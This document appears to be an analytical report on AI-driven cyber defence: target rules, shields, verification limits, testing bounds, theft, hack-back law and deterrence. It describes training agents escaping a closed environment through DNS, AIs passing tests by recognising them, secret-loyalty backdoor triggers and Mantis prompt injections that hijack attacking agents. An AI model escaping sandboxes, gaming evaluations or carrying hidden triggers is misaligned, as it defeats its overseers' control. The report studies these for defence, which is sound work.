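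The adjustment rule would be a problem in a weapon. In the software test *η* was 0.3, so with a 5% target, *λ* rose by 0.285 after a mistake and fell by 0.015 after a safe decision. Nineteen safe decisions therefore cancelled out one mistake. If the agent would do harm without the penalty, the rule keeps lowering the penalty until the agent does harm again. This is acceptable for mistakes that people can easily correct, but not for shutting down a hospital. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits long-run rates better than very rare catastrophes.

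The rule also requires someone to find out whether each decision did harm, and the owner of a wiped laptop might not complain for days. The researchers show that a bounded delay weakens the guarantee only slightly in the long run, but the AI could hit many more machines in the meantime. The baseline action must also be harmless, and during an attack there may be no harmless action.

### Checking each action

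A shield is a separate program that checks every action before it happens and blocks those that break a rule. Unlike a penalty, it does not depend on the agent's objective. If the firm's shield permits deletion only on computers the detector has labelled hostile, the defensive AI cannot delete anything on other computers unless it bypasses the shield, though it might find another way to do the same damage. A working shield enforces the earlier condition *A* ⊆ *J*, which training could not guarantee.

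Developers already use shields with language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes Progent, which gives each action only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Either would help at the accounting firm. POLAR would be awkward for an armed defensive AI, though, because it would block the most powerful responses, which are also the hardest to reverse.

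A shield does not ensure that *J* ⊆ *H*, meaning that everything labelled hostile really is hostile. If the detector wrongly labels the backup server hostile, the shield will let the AI wipe it, even though the shield has applied its rule correctly.

Labels for the actions can be wrong too. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it "read-only" or "destructive". According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the standard describes these labels as advisory. A shield that trusted them would let through any destructive tool labeled read-only. On a computer that a rogue AI controlled, the rogue AI might provide the tools and choose their labels.

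Side effects are harder still for a shield to check. A sensible shield would let the AI revoke a stolen password, which is an ordinary, reversible action. But revoking it could break a payroll system that uses the same password, and the shield could prevent this only if somebody had recorded the connection beforehand.

### Acting only on clear cases

Arbital describes how AIs get round lists of forbidden actions, and recommends listing permitted actions instead, using narrow categories it calls conservative concepts. In its example, an AI given some examples of burritos should draw a fairly simple boundary around them that includes as few other things as possible. The AI might then fail to recognise an unusual burrito, but whatever it makes should be a burrito.

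Narrow categories address the ambiguity that makes training risky. Of the 64 rules that fitted the training examples earlier, the most conservative allows attacks only on systems that are attacking somebody, run an AI model and are missing from the firm's list of approved machines. An employee's new laptop is missing from the list but is not attacking anyone, so an AI following this rule would leave it alone. Because harmless systems greatly outnumber hostile ones, even a slightly narrower rule can prevent many wrongful strikes.

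A strict definition of a target can make the defensive AI miss infected computers. Suppose 25 of the firm's 40 infected computers meet the definition, and the other 15 look doubtful because the rogue AI is inactive on them. The defensive AI clears the 25 and leaves the 15. If the remaining copies become active and double every ten minutes, there will be 40 again in about a quarter of an hour.

An intelligent opponent would also learn what the definition covers. A rogue AI would need to avoid only one of the three features, so it could add itself to the list of approved machines, and the defensive AI would then have to ignore it. Broadening the definition to catch it would bring back some of the false positives. However, framing a harmless computer would be harder than before, because the rogue AI would have to fake all three features instead of one.

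A missed target matters less if the firm can deal with it in another way. The firm could disconnect the 15 doubtful computers, which requires much weaker evidence than wiping them. A narrow rule for destruction and a broader one for isolation would therefore suit the firm well. These two rules would not help a hunter that finds a doubtful copy on a stranger's computer and cannot isolate it.

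## Can it be proved or tested in advance that only hostile systems will be hit?

Before the accounting firm lets its defensive AI delete anything, it might want a guarantee that the AI will keep to the target rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that a guarantee for a powerful AI needs three components:

- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. For a target rule, it would have to define both harm and hostility.
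- A world model predicts what each action would lead to, such as which services would stop if the AI revoked a password.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. It might produce a proof that the AI never breaks the rule, or a limit on how often it does.

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no verifier can work for every program. It is much less clear whether this prevents anyone from verifying one particular defensive AI.

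### A program that contradicts its detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. By a virus he meant a program that can copy itself, perhaps in altered form, into other programs. Imagine a detector *D* that always gives the right answer. Somebody could then write a program that works as follows:

1. It runs *D* on its own code.
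2. If *D* reports a virus, it infects nothing.
3. If *D* reports no virus, it infects another program.

*D* is wrong either way, so no detector can be perfect. A rogue AI with a stolen copy of the firm's detector could use much the same trick, attacking only when it found that the detector would pass it as harmless.

Cohen argues that watching what a program does cannot give perfect detection either. By his definition, a compiler (a program that turns a programmer's code into software) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) also describes a helpful virus that asks permission before compressing files to save space. So even a perfect virus detector would flag some systems that aren't hostile.

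Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no program can always determine whether another program has a given behaviour, if some programs have that behaviour and others lack it. The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans applies Turing's result to viruses. Evans takes any program *P*, redirects its changes to temporary files so that it cannot infect anything itself, and adds an instruction to infect a file once *P* finishes. The combined program is a virus only if *P* finishes, so a perfect virus detector could determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

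Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, replace the infection with an instruction that harms humans and show, by the same argument, that no program can always determine whether another will harm people. They conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence, and that even the best possible detector would sometimes be wrong. In the paper's 2016 draft, they acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without formal guarantees and trust them for practical purposes, but they doubt that this trust would extend to a superintelligence.

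Rice's theorem applies only to behaviour, so a defender can still check whether a file contains a known set of weights.

The theorems also allow a one-sided guarantee. They rule out a detector that is always right, but the target rule forbids only false positives. A detector could run each suspicious program in a sealed copy of the network and flag it only after it attacked something. If programs behaved the same way in the copy, this detector would have no false positives, but it might never flag a rogue AI that kept delaying its attack. In theory, a defensive AI could therefore avoid ever hitting a harmless system or avoid ever missing a hostile one, but no AI can do both for every possible program.

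### Choosing a program that can be verified

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorems concern arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a designer can choose a program that is easy to verify.

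Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. They anticipated the objection that it could be restricted, and argue that a more restricted one could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since useful problems are not arbitrary either. CSER is right that the theorem does not make safe AI impossible. But its suggestion would severely restrict an agent that defends networks, because today's hacking agents constantly write and run new programs.

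*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AIs from parts that designers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always finishes, and in principle somebody could check every possible input. In practice, a language model has far too many possible inputs to check. A prompt of only 100 characters takes up 800 bits, which allows about 10^241 different prompts.

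Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default, much like a shield. However, an agent runs its model in a loop, and checking single outputs does not guarantee that the agent will stop or that a series of acceptable outputs will have an acceptable result. Limiting the number of steps would ensure that the agent stops, but the combined result could still be unacceptable.

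According to Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, it may be possible to certify one fixed system, but no general method can determine whether a certified system will still be safe after it modifies itself. A second AI could supervise the first, but then somebody would have to verify the supervisor. This result also concerns arbitrary cases, so a designer can avoid the problem by forbidding self-modification and repeating the verification after every update. That would suit the accounting firm but not RAND's proposed digital vermin, which would have to modify themselves to survive.

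All these ways round the theorems depend on choosing the program, and the defender does not choose its opponent's program. In the earlier notation, *A* ⊆ *J* (attacking only what the AI judges hostile) is a property of the defensive AI, so designers can try to build an AI that provably has it. But *J* ⊆ *H* (judging only hostile systems hostile) also depends on everybody else's software, including software a rogue AI has written to be hard to analyse.

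The firm can refuse to run unverified programs on its own computers. It doesn't need to recognise hostility to get this strong protection, but this is a rule for blocking programs rather than destroying them. Almost no software today comes with a proof, so a hunter AI that deleted every unverified program from strangers' computers would delete nearly everything on them.

### Writing down what counts as harm

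Even a perfect verifier would need a specification of what counts as hostile, and that depends on what people want. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. The same code could be a malicious program, an ad blocker that the computer's owner installed, or something the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

Researchers have made more progress on defining harm. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If *U* measures how good an outcome is for somebody, the basic idea is:

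harm = max(0, *U* after the default action − *U* after the actual action)

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead count an action as harmful only if the outcome is worse for the person than a default level *d* and the action caused that outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) is whether a different action would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were.

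The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a defensive AI wipes the payroll server just before an intruder would have scrambled it. On the first definition, with doing nothing as the default, the AI did no harm, because the payroll would have been lost anyway. The second definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the intruder never scrambled the server. The payroll would then have survived if the AI had not wiped it, so the AI caused the loss, and it did harm if losing the payroll leaves the firm below *d*.

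The second answer seems better, particularly if the AI could have saved the server. But it depends on *d*, and Richens and colleagues object that this default level varies from case to case. Suppose an infected laptop with all its files is worth 6 to its owner, and a clean laptop without them is worth 4. If the AI removes both the intruder and the files, the second definition says it has harmed the owner when *d* is 5 but not when *d* is 3. Under the first definition, the harm is 2 whatever *d* is. A target rule that used the second definition would need somebody to set *d* for every stranger whose computer the AI might affect.

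Both definitions also need a causal model, which specifies how each event affects the others. An AI that had just arrived on a stranger's computer would know too little to build a good one.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible approaches to specifications, world models and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. A target rule written in plain English and interpreted by another AI would be at level 2 of 7 for specifications. A learned simulator of the world that nobody can inspect would be at level 1 of 5 for world models. Verifiers range from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give a strong guarantee.

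Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes two objections. The first is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for existing tools to verify. This does not rule out the whole proposal, since the verifier could check each action the AI proposed without examining its weights. The second objection, which is more serious, is that if a proof is based on a world model, somebody must still show that the model matches reality.

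Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates these limits with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software.

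*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a supporter of the proposal, replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and if that is true, a proof based on it can still be useful. The AI's operators could also monitor whether reality matched the model, and switch to a simpler backup system if it did not.

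This approach could work fairly well on the accounting firm's own network. The firm may not know exactly what will happen when the AI revokes a password, but it could establish that at most five services depend on that password. On a stranger's computer, the AI could often be sure only that deleting a program might affect almost anything. A verifier using such a cautious model would reject nearly every deletion, so the hunter AI would be safe but useless.

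Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps should hold with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. Verifying short periods of operation would therefore help if the AI could stop safely at the end of each one, but stopping during an attack might let the intruder finish.

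### What machine-checked proofs can now do

The verifier has improved more than any other component since 2024. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. No human could read it all, but Lean's checker confirmed it. The checker might contain a bug, so programmers have written several independent versions to compare.

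The same method works on software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and that several companies are building AIs to do it in hours or days. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its AI, Aleph, had solved 94% of a benchmark for verifying real-world software. AI may also make proofs easier to maintain. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes assigning an AI agent to repair a seven-year-old proof that no longer worked with the latest tools, although the code was still correct.

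Dalrymple's research programme has moved towards this kind of work. ARIA, the British agency that funds it, broadened it beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware (ARIA, 2025). Since May 2026 it has concentrated on tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has asked researchers which security-critical systems they can verify today.

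This could be very useful for the accounting firm. An AI might prove that the deletion tool touches only programs on an approved list, that only two named people can change the list, and that the tool makes a backup before each deletion. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, so the firm would still need to protect its machines. But a proof about the tool would hold however badly the defensive AI behaved, as long as the AI had no other way to delete anything.

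Like a shield, though, the tool would be only as reliable as the list it used. Metz notes that people still have to specify how software should behave before an AI can verify it. Nobody has written a specification of "hostile" that a proof checker could use, and making provers faster does not produce one.

Faster provers would help more with using verification to protect systems, which doesn't require defining hostility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI rewrite old software and prove that the new version has no bugs.

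### Three million clean trials

Without a proof, the firm could test the AI on many harmless systems and count its mistakes. If the AI wrongly attacks a fraction *p* of them, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Searching a million systems for a hundred hostile ones required a false-positive rate below roughly one in a million. To show that the AI meets this standard, the firm would need about three million trials without a mistake, or about 4.7 million with one mistake.

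Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car travels a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The same formula gives only about 63% confidence in that conclusion.

Three million trials are feasible for software. At an hour each, they would take about 342 years on one cyber range, but less than two weeks on 10,000 running at once. Making the trials independent is harder. If engineers ran 3,000 trials on each of 1,000 practice networks, they would learn a great deal about those networks and much less about any others.

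The bound also assumes that the systems in the tests resemble those the AI will meet, but an opponent can make sure they don't. Suppose one harmless system in 100 million has an unusual combination of features that always makes the AI attack. Three million random trials would have a 97% chance of missing it. The AI's error rate on ordinary systems would be very low, but a rogue AI that discovered the combination could plant it on 1,000 harmless computers, and the defensive AI would attack all of them.

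Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. Developers can use another AI to search for failures before an opponent does. This is well worth doing, but even if the search finds nothing, an opponent who is better at searching may still find a failure.

The bound also fails if the AI can recognise a test. If it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 30,000 of the three million trials would be evidence about real use, and the bound would be one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Making this correction requires knowing how often the AI recognised a test, and an AI that recognised every test could pass any number of them.

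More realistic tests would be harder for an AI to recognise. But some agents have already attacked real companies while believing they were in a simulation, so an AI's behaviour may depend on what it believes about its surroundings, even when it is wrong. Testing on real systems would remove the difference between the test and real use, but each mistake would damage somebody's computer.

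## Could the weapon be turned on others?

Even if the accounting firm's defensive AI passes every test and attacks only hostile systems, people can still change its targets. A thief who copies it can remove the rule that limits its targets, and its owner can change what counts as hostile. Foreign governments may also feel threatened, because they can see what the AI can do but not whom it would attack.

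### Theft

The rule that limits the model to hostile targets depends on its training and on the programs around it. A thief could run the model without those programs and fine-tune it to attack anyone, much as OpenAI made its own test models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

Governments have lost control of weapons before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that came from the NSA. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows, and within three months other people had built it into two destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. Any rules the NSA had for choosing targets did not bind the people who later used its tools.

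Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw before either worm appeared, but many owners had not installed it. A stolen defensive AI would be a worse problem, because no patch can remove a general skill at finding flaws. The thief would also need less expertise, since the AI could operate the tools itself.

A defensive AI may not be very hard to steal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. An attacker may not need to steal the model if the company offers it as a service. *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (IR Global, 2026) notes that a Chinese hacking group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to automate its attacks. Anthropic later limited the release of its Mythos model for fear of similar misuse.

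A hunter/killer AI would be especially exposed because it has to work on machines that the rogue AI controls. If it brings its weights onto those machines, the rogue AI may be able to copy them. It could instead stay in a data centre and send only commands, but the rogue AI might still record each attack and reuse it on somebody else's computer. Vermeer warns that such an AI tool could become "a secondary problem".

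### Forged orders and the off switch

A rogue AI could give the defensive AI orders without stealing it, by hiding instructions in the intruder's files and messages, which the defensive AI has to read. Researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a note that seemed to come from the firm's head of security might list a competitor's server as infected.

Newer models often recognise such tricks, as attacking agents did in all 30 of Pasquini and colleagues' honeypot runs. A defensive AI built on similar models might do as well, but by the statistical rule of three, 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. An intruder can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an intruder who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

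The firm could reduce this danger by having the defensive AI accept targets only from a list with a valid cryptographic signature. A note in a file could then not add a target, however convincing it was. The intruder might still take over the computer that signs the list. The firm could guard against this by requiring signatures from two people on separate machines, but that would slow down every response.

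The off switch creates a similar problem, since anyone who can operate it can disarm the defender. Vermeer raises this worry about digital vermin. The worry is realistic, because the FBI used the PlugX malware's own self-delete command against it.

A signature would make the stop command harder to forge, but an opponent could also block its delivery. If the defensive AI runs until it receives a stop command, an opponent that cuts its connection prevents people from stopping it. If it instead needs a signed renewal every hour to keep running, an opponent can disarm it within the hour by cutting the connection.

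The hourly renewal suits the accounting firm because its staff can unplug the infected computers if the AI stops. Whether to require renewal is much harder to decide in the emergency that Vermeer considers, where a defender that stopped might leave nothing else to oppose the rogue AI. But people should also be especially reluctant to release a self-spreading weapon on weak evidence when nobody can recall it.

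### An owner who redefines "hostile"

Signatures keep outsiders from choosing the targets, but they don't stop the owner from choosing illegitimate ones. If the firm's director signs a list that includes a rival's server or the laptop of a journalist who criticized the firm, the AI will attack them. Training a model to respect its user's scope, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, does not help when the user includes such targets in the scope.

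A government can also redefine who counts as hostile. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* describes a proposal in the US Senate to license private hackers, as governments once licensed privateers to capture enemy ships. The hackers could attack any foreign person or group that the president identified as responsible for or sponsoring cyberattacks on Americans, and they would keep a share of what they seized. The bill forbids operations against US citizens and entities, but the president would largely decide who else was hostile.

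Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who try to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. The report argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
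- The people who build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and show itself only later.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

A defensive AI with harmful capabilities could do work that a human security team might refuse to do, and its owner might be the only person with anything so powerful. It could also have a secret loyalty, in the form of a hidden exception in its target rule, such as "treat the election commission as hostile when this phrase appears". Three million random trials would almost certainly not include the phrase, so they would not reveal the exception.

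The report is mainly about systems more capable than today's, and hacking alone does not give anyone control of a country. But a leader could do a lot of damage with much less, for instance by shutting down an opposition party's computers the week before an election.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

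Sharing access to the defensive AI among several organisations makes a coup harder but theft easier. If each organisation holding the AI had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% with one holder to about 18% with ten. It might be better to keep the AI in one well-guarded place and require several parties to approve each use.

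The AI itself could also refuse improper orders. But if it overruled its owner about who was hostile, it would resemble Byrnes's friendly AGI that nobody can correct, which has its own dangers. It would be safer if it could refuse to attack but never resisted being switched off. Its owner could still retrain it to obey, but that would probably involve more people and leave more records than giving a single order.

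### What the law allows

The law also limits what owners can do, and it is changing. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The accounting firm may delete a rogue AI's copy from its own machines, but breaking into the rented servers ("hacking back") would normally be a crime, even though the attack came from them.

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorise vetted companies to attack foreign criminal hackers, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) explains that the memorandum does not change the anti-hacking laws. A company must have a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and set aside $1 million,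 which the government can collect if the company does not meet its obligations. The permitted actions include the "destruction of information systems".

The government chooses the targets, but the memorandum does not explain how. It gave the two departments two months to settle some of the open questions. Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026) reports that the security executive Chris Wysopal does not want to take part in the programme because a company could take down a hospital's servers by mistake. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, points out that the companies' operations abroad would almost certainly break local law.

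Japan has instead given the power to its police and armed forces, subject to an independent commission. A former chief of the Sapporo High Court heads the commission, according to The Straits Times. TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations* reports that the government had to reinterpret Article 9 of the constitution, which restricts military action.

The power to collect and act on communications data takes effect on 23 November 2027, and until then the authorities may have less information for choosing targets. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) expects that the authorities may act against malicious systems on equipment owned by companies that rent out servers. The communications powers also partly restrict a constitutional right to secrecy. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile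 servers* notes that this raises the question of how to keep the government from overusing them.

Neither approach fits a hunter AI well. A hunter pursuing the model that spread across four countries in under three hours would have needed permission from all four governments in that time. Governments could give permission in advance, but they would then be approving a rule for choosing targets rather than each target, and would need much more confidence in the rule.

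### The victims of an unarmed defender

These laws are a response to real harm. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to FBI figures cited by Latina Lista. People over 60 reported about $7.7 billion of those losses. Many of the criminals work from countries whose courts will not act against them. A rule that protects every server from counterattack also protects the servers of criminals who ignore the rule.

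This is a strong argument against treating inaction as harmless. In the earlier inequality, *L* is the harm that waiting does to real people, even if nobody blames the defender for it. A purely passive defender also lets an attacker try again at little risk.

But the size of the losses does not show that counterattacks would reduce them. TechRadar notes that criminals can undo a months-long operation against an online forum by moving the forum to another server. It therefore favors hitting their physical infrastructure instead, although criminals who rent equipment can replace that too.

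Japan's experience is also mixed evidence. The Straits Times' *Japan goes on the offensive against cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Chinese military hackers got into Japan's most sensitive defence networks, a breach that became known in 2020. The NSA found the intrusion after Japan's own experts had missed it. Even with the power to strike back, Japan could not have responded until someone noticed the attack.

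### What other governments see

Suppose a government builds a hunter AI solely to remove rogue AIs. The AI must be able to break into computers in other countries, stay there and destroy software. A neighbouring government would see a tool that could shut down its power stations. That government might build its own hunter AI, and the first government would then feel less safe than before.

A security dilemma arises when measures that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to others. In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, Rohlf (2024) argues that AI could make this dilemma worse because the same tools serve both attack and defence. He also expects states to run these tools autonomously, which could cause further misunderstandings.

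Showing the neighbour the target rule would help only a little, because the neighbour would have to check that the rule it was shown was the one in use, and the owner could change it the next day by editing a list. Public statements do not always reassure either. A senior Japanese official told TV Asahi that the country's new power was comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026).

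### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this mutual fear as a deterrent. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and the threat would discourage both from starting them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

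The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert interference, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. If the rival continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The proposal recommends that states explain this ladder to each other, improve their cyberattacks to avoid having to use missiles, and learn to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services.

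MAIM therefore needs its own target rule, which must define a "destabilising project" rather than a "hostile system". The main example of such a project is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this threshold comes very late and is hard to see from abroad. AI also takes over research gradually, so a country could approach the threshold in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but under MAIM, states would accept them because of the threat of sabotage, and a state cannot make a precise threat about something it cannot yet observe.

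MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a state values success at *G*, giving up at zero and successful sabotage at −*c*, and sabotage works with probability *s*. The state will give up only if:

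*s* > *G* / (*G* + *c*)

If *G* is 100 and *c* is 10, sabotage would have to work more than 91% of the time. Raising *c* to 100 lowers the requirement to 50%, but the attacker would have to hit much more than the AI project to do that. MIRI similarly worries that a state whose sabotage is unreliable will turn to broader punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

A misjudgement could start a conflict that neither side wanted. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. A country could also miss a real bid, because counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for that reason. Each side has a reason to attack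 first if it expects the other to attack on such unreliable evidence.

The proposal also conflicts with protection against theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI while still allowing rival states to watch and sabotage it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

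The point about the race is fair, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more critical of deterrence, agrees that a race also raises the risk of escalation. The point about imprecise thresholds is less convincing, because a country knows when it has shut down another's power grid but may not know how its rival will interpret a large training run. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a race to superintelligence to bring confrontations that are potentially more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, with much less clarity about the rules.

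Other researchers would rather make countries harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A spare data centre or a hospital that can work offline reduces what an enemy gains by striking first, and neither can be used to attack anyone.

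Rohlf warns that better defences could alarm states that rely on cheap hacking to spy on stronger rivals, because they would lose their access. Those states would probably fear better defences less than a hunter AI, since they would be losing an advantage rather than facing a new weapon.

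## Which designs need a weaker guarantee?

A hunter AI that picks its own targets has to judge them correctly, leave everything else alone and keep its effects from spreading. The guarantee can be weaker if the defending AI cannot attack, or if people can easily undo its mistakes. These designs provide less protection, and each still depends on something that could fail.

### Keeping the attackers on a closed range

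*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of agent. Offensive agents would stay on isolated cyber ranges, where a tamper-evident log would record everything they did. When one broke into a copy of a program, developers would turn the record of the attack into a patch and a test for the same flaw. Developers would also use the offensive agents to train defensive ones, which find and repair flaws but do not attack, and only the defensive agents would leave the range.

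An agent like this could protect the accounting firm without a target rule, because patching a computer that isn't hostile doesn't damage it. But it could do nothing about the rogue AI's rented servers, which would keep running until the cloud company cut them off.

The released agent would have to remain purely defensive. Zhuo and colleagues expect it to work at machine speed without an attacker's range of actions, but report no experiment testing this. If the symmetry thesis is right, the agent would still have most of an attacker's knowledge, so it would have to differ from an attacker mainly in its tools and passwords, which a thief could replace.

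The range would also have to stay closed. Most of the incidents of summer 2026 are weak evidence about whether it would, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and an error had left it open in Irregular's tests. But OpenAI's agents did get out of a closed environment, and it happened again in the autumn. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September while trying to find out who wrote a blog post. It got round the network restrictions through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.

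OpenAI then found other agents that had used DNS to reach outside services. In some cases, the company had considered an attempt a failure because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had gone through. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access.

Zhuo and colleagues would also grade each version of an offensive agent by its measured skill and use the grade to decide where it may run. Such grades can quickly go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision soon enough. In February, the best result Zhuo and colleagues listed on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, was 12.5%. In November, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had broken into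 26 of the benchmark's 40 applications (65%). The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a grade from February would probably have been too low by November.

Even so, guarding a few ranges should be easier than supervising a hunter AI on every computer it visits. The proposal also fits what many AI companies already do, since they need a place to test their models' hacking skills.

### Traps that only an intruder should meet

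A defender can also use a weapon that works only on intruders. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system called Mantis, which places decoy services with obvious weaknesses beside the real ones. When an intruder exploits a decoy, Mantis hides instructions in the reply, a technique known as prompt injection. Humans do not normally see these instructions, but a language model reads them and may obey.

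Mantis has two modes. One sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes its owner's time and money. The other gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

The researchers tested Mantis on three attacking agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents succeeded in 89% of their attacks without Mantis and in fewer than 3% with it. Whether it was used to stall the attacker or to hack it, Mantis succeeded about 95% of the time. The researchers chose practice machines that were very easy to break into, because an agent that quickly finds the real weakness has less time to fall for a decoy.

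The stalling mode needs a much weaker guarantee than a hunter AI, because it damages nobody's computer and a harmless visitor would lose only time and money. The counterattack is much riskier, because the attacking computer may belong to another victim, like the Modal customer in the Hugging Face incident.

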